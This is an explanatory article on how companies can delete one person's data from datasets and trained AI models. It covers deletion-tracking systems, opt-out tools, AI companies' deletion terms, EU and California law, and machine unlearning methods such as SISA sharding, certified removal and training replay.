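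Without the system, programmers mostly forgot to handle deletion. Between April and July 2019, 40 Instagram programmers created 70 new types of link and wrote deletion code for only 14. When the system forced programmers to choose, an expert reviewer agreed with 326 of 334 choices, or 97.6%. That rate is good for a single link, but if Maria's data depended on five such choices, and mistakes were independent, all five would be right about 89% of the time.

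The mistakes risked deleting too little as well as too much. Programmers had marked 23 kinds of life event, including weddings and house moves, to be kept after the owner deleted their account. DELF caught this error before Facebook switched off the older code that had been deleting these events properly. In October 2019, a change at Instagram allowed people who shared a photograph to delete the original, and about 17,000 photographs disappeared, some of them with tens of millions of likes and comments. A faulty clean-up job also deleted about 100 million records of users' devices.

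Facebook could restore the photographs and the devices because DELF temporarily logs what it deletes. The log makes wrongful deletions reversible, but it also keeps another copy of data that other people wanted erased. Facebook's policy at the time allowed up to 90 days to delete data and up to 90 more to remove it from backups.

Half of the regulators who responded to the EDPB's survey raised concerns about backups, and many organisations had no specific procedure for erasing people's data from them. The EDPB accepts that altering a backup is not always advisable. When it isn't, the organisation should keep a record of erasure requests so that it can carry them out again on any system it restores. For a model developer, that means checking the record before training on restored data.

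DELF covers only databases in which a program can look up a single item. It leaves out the data warehouses that companies use for analytics and machine learning, which store logs by date and often have no index for finding one record. The error rates therefore come from the part of Facebook where deletion was easiest. For these warehouses, Cohn-Gordon and colleagues mention alternatives such as keeping everything for only a short time, or encrypting data with a key that the company can later destroy.

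A leaked 2021 memo by privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising and business team, which Vice reported on in 2022, describes the harder part. The engineers compared users' data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could put it back in the bottle. They wrote that they lacked adequate control over how their systems used data, so they could not confidently promise not to use certain data for a certain purpose.

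Facebook denied that the memo showed it was breaking the law, and said the memo left out its extensive processes and controls. But its representatives told Vice that the company lacked technical control over every piece of data, and described a flag that travels with data whose owner has opted out of its use in advertising. The memo is about advertising and is five years old, so it is weak evidence about how Facebook trains models today. But it suggests that a company can identify its users without knowing where their data has gone.

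Hospitals may be no better able to trace a person's data. Porter and colleagues say that most health systems lack robust tools for data lineage, even for ordinary analytics, so they can't credibly show that they have fully carried out a deletion request.

### Search tools and opt-outs by username

A person's data is easier to find when the dataset comes from a site with usernames. The Stack, a collection of source code that the BigCode research project released in 2022, comes from GitHub, where every project belongs to an account. A web page called "Am I in The Stack?" lists the projects under a given username, and the owner can ask BigCode to remove them. BigCode leaves those projects out of later versions and requires users of the dataset to switch to an up-to-date version.

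Searching by username is precise, but a username identifies only a project's owner, not everyone who wrote code for it. If someone copied Maria's code into their own project, it appears under that person's name. Releasing a new version of the dataset also doesn't change a model already trained on the old one.

Other tools search the text itself. Infini-gram, released in 2024, can find any exact phrase in collections of trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models that appear word for word in the training data. Maria could use such a tool to look for her email address or an unusual sentence from her blog. A search for her name would also return text about other people named Maria Silva, and an exact search would miss paraphrases. These tools also need access to the training data, which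 the companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish.

### What AI companies promise

The deletion terms that leading AI companies offered consumers in 2025 dealt mainly with stored conversations and future training. These terms change often.

- Anthropic said that it would not use deleted conversations for future training. It told customers who switched off training that their data would stay in models it had already trained and in training runs already under way.
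- OpenAI said that it removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons and for chats it had already separated from the user's account. Its training opt-out applied to new conversations.
- Google said that it could keep Gemini chats that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, even if the user deleted them, because it stored them separately from the account.

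None of the three offered to remove a customer's data from a finished model. The exceptions at OpenAI and Google cover chats that the company has already separated from the customer's account, so deletion by account no longer removes them.

A customer who wants to keep her conversations out of a model therefore does best to opt out before having them. Deleting them later may work if the company has not yet trained on them, but she usually cannot find out whether it has.

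### European law on trained models

Porter and colleagues say it is still legally untested whether Article 17 applies to the parameters of a trained model. The EDPB's main statement on the subject, Opinion 28/2024 from December 2024, treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, through an attack or ordinary queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to decide this case by case. If a developer trained a model on data unlawfully, regulators can order the developer to erase the data and, in some cases, the model.

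When the GDPR applies to a model, CNIL says that a developer who still has the training data can delete the person's records and retrain, and should consider this unless the burden would be disproportionate. Whether it is disproportionate depends mostly on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its disclosure could do. The developer can group requests and retrain periodically. It normally has one month to respond, and can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. After retraining, it has to give its users the new version, if necessary with a contract that requires them to switch.

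CNIL also recommends waiting a while between assembling a dataset and training on it, so that people can object while their data is still easy to delete. When a developer can't tell whether its model has memorised something about a person, CNIL recommends telling that person that the model may have done so.

The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping, published for consultation in July 2026, put less weight on retraining and acknowledge that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. If a developer has accidentally scraped sensitive data, such as information about health or politics, the EDPB expects the developer to remove it from its datasets on request, provided the request plausibly indicates that the data is sensitive. If the model still reveals such data, the developer should immediately block those outputs. Unlearning may become an alternative to filters and retraining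 if it can one day guarantee deletion.

An output filter would stop the chatbot from telling strangers about Maria's health, which may be what she cares about most, but the developer has to know what to block.

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A company that receives coded conversations from a partner may therefore have no duty to erase Maria's, while the partner does. The EDPB has since adopted guidelines on anonymisation that take the ruling into account, according to IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority.

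Some newer rules cover only future uses of data. Porter and colleagues note that the European Health Data Space, an EU system for sharing health records, lets patients opt out of future uses of their data for purposes such as research, but does not let them have it removed from models already trained. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of tracing what each person contributed.

The GDPR had not changed by late November 2026. The position EU governments agreed in October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), is only their starting point for talks with the European Parliament. White reports that the position would add standards for pseudonymisation and make it easier to train AI on personal data. Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), published in the German outlet Netzpolitik on 17 November, still describes the changes as planned.

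### California's rules

California's main privacy law lets people ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them. This covers Maria's conversations with the chatbot, but not necessarily what the company scraped from a forum, since it did not collect that from her. A business can leave data in a backup until the backup is restored or next used commercially.

An amendment in force since January 2025 states that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This suggests that a deletion request could apply to a model, but the amendment does not specify how a business should comply.

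California also has a separate law for data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send one deletion request to every registered broker through a state website, and brokers had to start processing the requests in August. Because these people have no accounts with the brokers, the brokers match details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers against their own files. If a broker can't verify a request, it must still stop selling or sharing that person's data. An AI company that is not a broker has none of these duties, and copies a broker has already sold remain with the buyers after the broker deletes its own.

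## Building training so that one person can be removed

Once a company has found all of a customer's records, it still has to remove their influence from its model, which is much easier if it prepared for deletion before training. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that the trained model and the records to delete are not always enough for this, because two datasets can produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion.

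Suppose a model stores only the largest number in its training data. It stores 10 whether it trained on 3, 7 and 10 or on 3, 9 and 10. If someone deletes the 10, the new model should store 7 in the first case and 9 in the second, but the old model contains neither number. The developer therefore has to keep something else, such as the remaining data, copies of the model from earlier in training, or a log. How much work a deletion takes depends on what the developer kept and whether it is organised by record or by person.

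### A separate model for each part of the data

The best-known exact method is SISA training, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Machine Unlearning*. The letters stand for its four steps:

1. **Sharded.** Split the training records at random into equal parts called shards (say, 20), with each record in only one shard.
2. **Isolated.** Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between them.
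3. **Sliced.** Divide each shard into slices. Train its model on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving a copy before adding each slice.
4. **Aggregated.** Give every query to all 20 models and take a majority vote.

To delete a record, the developer finds its shard, loads the model saved before the record's slice was added, and retrains from there without the record. The other 19 models never trained on it, so they stay unchanged. The retraining covers at most a twentieth of the data, and using thin slices cuts that work by about a third on average.

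The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards with 50 slices each. Deletion was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, deletion was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of images with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 points. In a test on CIFAR-100 with ten shards, starting from a model already trained on public images reduced the loss of accuracy to about four points.

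The three speed-ups are for deleting 8, 18 and 39 records. A single person with 50 records would exceed all of them.

### Keeping one person's records together

Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning for a user who may have several records, but their cost analysis treats each request as one record in a random shard. Suppose a person's 50 records are scattered at random over 20 shards. A given shard has none of them with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the expected number of shards with at least one is

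20 × (1 − 0.95^50) ≈ 18.5

The developer then has to retrain nearly every model. If all 50 records are in one shard, the developer has to retrain only one.

Slices work the same way. Retraining has to start from the earliest slice that contains any of the person's records, and with 50 records scattered over a shard, that slice is almost always near the beginning. The table shows the average share of the original training that the developer has to repeat, assuming very thin slices and training time proportional to the amount of data.

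| Location of the 50 records | Models to retrain | Training to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered over all shards and slices | 18.5 | 78% |
| In one shard, scattered over its slices | 1 | 5% |
| In one slice of one shard | 1 | 3% |

Sharding stops saving time once a batch exceeds about three deletion requests per shard, or 60 records for 20 shards. One person with 50 scattered records nearly reaches this limit. If the developer keeps each person's records in one shard, the limit is about 60 people.

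Keeping all of a person's records in one shard makes the shards uneven in size, because some people have far more records than others. The developer could limit the size of a heavy contributor's shard by putting few other people in it, but that shard's model would then be trained mostly on one person's records and would have little training data left if that person asked for deletion.

Keeping each person's data in one shard also means that each model learns from fewer people. With EEG from 149 adults in 20 shards, each model would learn from seven or eight people. If the developer scattered the EEG windows across shards at random, nearly every model would train on some windows from everyone. A model trained on seven people may learn their individual quirks instead of the signs of Parkinson's, and a vote among 20 such models may only partly correct this.

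Bourtoule and colleagues grouped records by how likely their owners were to request deletion, though they did not test storage by person. In their simulation of a company operating in three countries, this grouping produced 19 uneven shards and an accuracy of 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for equal shards. The records were photographs of house numbers, so the test measured the effect of uneven shards but not of separating different kinds of people. The researchers also warn that grouping people who are likely to request deletion, perhaps because a model is biased against them, could make its predictions less fair.

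Using less data can also reduce the work of deletion. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, propose a guarantee against an attacker who can see only what the system has stored. Suppose a developer trains on a random 5% of the records and discards the rest. Deleting any of the discarded 95% takes no further work. But unless the developer samples whole people, someone with 50 records has only an 8% chance that all of them were discarded.

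### Certified deletion

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, adjust the trained model with a formula and use noise to hide the remaining error. Their method is for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Training such a model is like finding the lowest point of a smooth bowl, where height represents error. Deleting a record moves the lowest point slightly, and the method estimates its new position with a Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the bowl:

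w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* is the current list of weights, w⁻ is the new one, Δ is the deleted record's contribution to the slope at w*, and H is the curvature of the error on the remaining records. In least-squares regression the curvature is constant, so the step produces exactly the retrained model. In logistic regression, a common classification method, the result is only close to the retrained model, and the error there still has a slight slope, called the gradient residual.

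Even a tiny residual can reveal that a record was deleted. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which one weight is zero unless a particular record was in the training data. If the weight is 0.0001 after the deletion, anyone who sees it knows the record was there. To prevent this, the developer adds a random term to the error before training. The term shifts the model by an unpredictable amount, which masks residuals up to a fixed limit. Within that limit, the result meets the (ε, δ) definition of approximate unlearning.

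Each deletion uses up some of the budget because it starts from the small error left by the previous one. After T deletions, the worst-case residual is T times the limit for one. If the developer deletes m records at once, the worst-case limit grows roughly with m², because the method calculates the curvature only once. The limit for 50 records is therefore about 50 times the single-record limit if the developer deletes them one by one, and about 2,500 times if it deletes them together. Limits calculated from the actual data were several orders of magnitude lower and grew roughly linearly, even for batches of ten. Once the running total exceeds the budget, the developer has to retrain from scratch.

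Allowing for more deletions requires more noise or a more constrained model, and both reduce accuracy. On a million photographs of scenes, allowing for more than 10,000 deletions lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining.

An allowance of 10,000 records would run out during the third patient's deletion if the records were EEG windows, with 3,599 per patient. Deleting people's unusual data may use it up faster. When Guo and colleagues removed handwritten digits, the oddly shaped ones needed the largest adjustments.

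The guarantee has an advantage for people with many records. Its ε covers everything deleted since the last full training, so deleting more records uses up the allowance but doesn't weaken the guarantee, whereas a record-level differential privacy guarantee weakens through group privacy.

For a deep network, the method can certify removal only from the final linear layer. The earlier layers must be trained on public data or with differential privacy, and if that privacy is record-level, the guarantee for a person with several records again depends on group privacy. In a test that allowed for ten deletions, Guo and colleagues combined private early layers with a certified final layer. At an ε of about 0.1, the combination was 71.2% accurate, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

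Deletion is harder to certify for models with many parameters. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that a single Newton step isn't enough for these models, even when deleting one record. Two steps need much less noise, but in its analysis the noise grows with m³/n, where m is the number of deleted records and n is the size of the training set. Deleting 50 records instead of one multiplies m³/n by 125,000. Further steps quickly reduce the noise if m³ is well below n.

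### How many records a model can lose

In *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021), Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues introduced deletion capacity, the largest number of records a method can delete while keeping its (ε, δ) guarantee and holding extra error on new data below a set limit. For a model with n training records, d parameters and a bowl-shaped error, their method can delete about n/d^(1/4) records. They point out that differentially private training, which can leave the model unchanged after a deletion, generally guarantees only about n/d^(1/2) deletions.

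Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and trained on a million EEG windows from 278 patients like the clinic's. Ignoring constants and the dependence on ε, the first formula gives 100,000 windows that can be deleted, or 27 patients, and the second gives 10,000 windows, or two patients. A heavy user can therefore use up a deletion allowance that would have covered thousands of people with one record each. A company that wants to promise deletion to a certain number of people has to limit how many records it trains on from each person.

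Better algorithms can't remove this problem entirely. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) proves a lower limit on error that grows with (m/n)², the square of the share of records deleted. The limit for deleting 50 records is 2,500 times the limit for deleting one.

### When requests respond to the model

SISA guarantees exact unlearning only if people's deletion requests are independent of the random choices made in training, such as which record went into which shard. But people may ask for deletion because of something the model revealed. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows how this breaks the guarantee.

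In their example, the training data contains two copies of every record, and the developer divides them at random among three shards. Each model is a lookup table that returns the right label for records in its shard and a blank for all others. About two-thirds of the time, the two copies of a record are in different shards, so two of the three models return the right label and the majority vote is correct. If both copies are in the same shard, the other two models return blanks, and the majority vote is blank.

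Suppose that everyone whose record gets the right label asks for deletion. Every remaining record has both copies in one shard, so the remaining system labels all of them wrong. A retrained system would divide the remaining records again and get about two-thirds of them right. Anyone can tell the two systems apart, even though SISA handled each request correctly.

Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA on three image collections. They guessed that each image was in the shard whose model was most confident about it, then deleted the images they had assigned to half of the shards. After full retraining, the models for those shards would have a 50% chance of being less accurate than the other half. With SISA, the results clearly differed from 50%. Keeping all of a person's records in one shard might make the attack easier, because an attacker could combine weak clues from 50 records to guess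 which shard it was.

Gupta and colleagues propose adding noise to the system's answers, so that the answers reveal little about the random choices. Each answer uses up part of a privacy budget, and the developer must retrain from scratch when the budget runs out. They acknowledge that the constants in their proof are too large to give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. In their experiments, modest noise during training stopped the attack, although it was too weak for the proof to apply.

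Methods without random choices are already safe, according to the same paper. A developer could therefore assign each person to a shard by a fixed calculation on their account number and set all the random seeds in advance. Retraining from scratch would then produce the same shards and models, provided the software and hardware gave identical results.

Gupta and colleagues also count Guo and colleagues' method as safe, reasoning that such methods add their noise after a deletion request. But Guo and colleagues' algorithm draws its noise before training, so the case for its safety is less clear. Cianfarani and Cohen report that definitions that ignore adaptive requests remain popular.

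*Forget Unlearning* (2022) proves that a method can satisfy a stricter version of Gupta and colleagues' definition, which covers adaptive requests, and still expose deleted records in the model it releases afterwards. Other people's requests may depend on what the old model revealed about a deleted record, so which records remain can also reveal that information.

### A separate part for each contributor

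Several designs keep each contributor's influence in a separate part of the system. In client-level federated unlearning, the contributor is a phone or an organisation. Another design gives each user an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on that user's data while the main model stays fixed. Developers can also train a full copy of the model for each contributor and merge the copies by averaging. Or they can train a block of parameters, called an expert, for each contributor, which the operator can switch off.

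| Design | What the developer can remove exactly | Where the person's influence can survive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning, restarted without the client | Everything the client contributed | The same person's records at other clients | Repeating the training with the remaining clients |
| One adapter per user | Everything the adapter learned | The main model, if it trained on the user's data | Storing every adapter, with no benefit from other users' data |
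| Merged models | The contributor's copy | Merging weights chosen using everyone's data, or training done after the merge | Storing every copy, and often lower accuracy than joint training |
| Switchable experts | The contributor's expert | Layers trained on everyone's data, including the router that chooses between experts | A large block of parameters for each contributor |

Restarting federated learning is expensive because the remaining clients have to take part again, and some may be offline or gone. It is tempting to subtract the departing client's past updates instead, but this isn't exact. Suppose the shared model is a single number that starts at 0. In each round, every client proposes moving it halfway towards the client's own value, and the server averages the proposals. Client A's value is 0 and client B's is 8:

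- In round 1, A proposes 0 and B proposes +4, so the model moves to 2.
- In round 2, A proposes −1 and B proposes +3, so the model moves to 3.

B's half of the two changes is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and subtracting it gives −0.5. If A had trained alone, the model would have stayed at 0. The difference comes from A's second proposal, which was a reaction to B. Real networks have millions of parameters and train over many rounds, so such reactions are much harder to separate out.

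Adapters suit personal services, such as a keyboard that learns how someone writes. An adapter with 10 million parameters takes about 20 megabytes at two bytes each, so a million users would need 20 terabytes. They suit the clinic less well, because a model needs many patients' data to learn what Parkinson's looks like. Abdullah X describes two designs that share more data. S3T separates the training data across a sequence of small components, and LMEraser divides private data among separately trained prompts. As with SISA's shards, deleting one person takes less work if that person's records are together.

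Merged models have a less obvious weakness. Suppose a developer averages N copies with equal weight, then publishes a new average without one contributor. Anyone who has the original base model and both averages can calculate

deleted copy − base = N × (old average − base) − (N − 1) × (new average − base)

This recovers the deleted copy exactly, along with everything it memorised. The deletion is exact, but it exposes the contributor, just as publishing a sum before and after removing a number reveals that number.

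Switching off an expert works only if it was trained separately. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, all the experts and the router train together, so each contributor's data influences many parts. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, lets each data owner train an expert alongside a fixed public model, and an operator can later leave that expert out. This is practical for a publisher or a hospital, but an expert is far too large to train and store for each person. If a patient asks the hospital to erase her data, the hospital has to either retrain its expert without that data or withdraw the expert and lose what it learned from every other patient.

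Another approach, from *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, is to train a model on anonymised records, save it, and then fine-tune it on the originals. After a deletion request, the developer returns to the saved model and fine-tunes it on only the remaining originals. One way to anonymise the records is to put similar ones in small groups and shuffle the identifying details within each group. This works if each person has one record. But a patient's EEG windows resemble each other, so a group might contain only her windows, and shuffling them would not hide her.

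### Replaying the training run

Abdullah X's replay method keeps a single ordinary model and reruns its logged training from the last checkpoint that the deleted records had not affected. The log has to contain the order of the records and, for each small group of them, the random seed, the learning rate, and the update that the group belongs to. Each checkpoint also has to include the state of the optimizer, which uses past updates to decide the size of the next one.

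For a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log took about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint. Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of that model's 20,256 records. As in the smaller TOFU experiment, the replayed model exactly matched a separate run, including the optimizer's state. The two runs shared most of their code, so the match can't rule out a mistake common to both.

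The replay took 3,136 seconds, and the original run had taken 3,183. The replay saved hardly any time because, as with Maria's 400 scattered records, the first deleted record appeared near the start. For m scattered records and one pass through a large dataset, the expected share of the run to repeat is about

m / (m + 1)

On average, deleting one record requires repeating half the training run, and deleting a person's 50 records requires repeating 98% of it. If the person's records appear consecutively, the average falls to about half. However, training on one person's records in a block may make the model worse, which is why developers normally shuffle their data. With five passes over the data, every record appears in the first pass, so deleting even one record requires repeating at least 80% of the run.

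Data used late in training takes less computation to remove. In a smaller model, Abdullah X deleted 1% of the records from late in the run, and the replay had to repeat only 41% of the updates. If a company can predict which people are most likely to withdraw, it could therefore train on their data last.

All the experiments further trained existing models on a single graphics processor. Large language models train on thousands of processors at once, where small differences in the order of calculations can change the result. Abdullah X also tested only one deletion per run. In a real service, people would keep requesting deletions, and any checkpoint saved after a person's data first appeared would still contain that person's influence. After each request, the developer would have to delete or replace those checkpoints before handling the next one.
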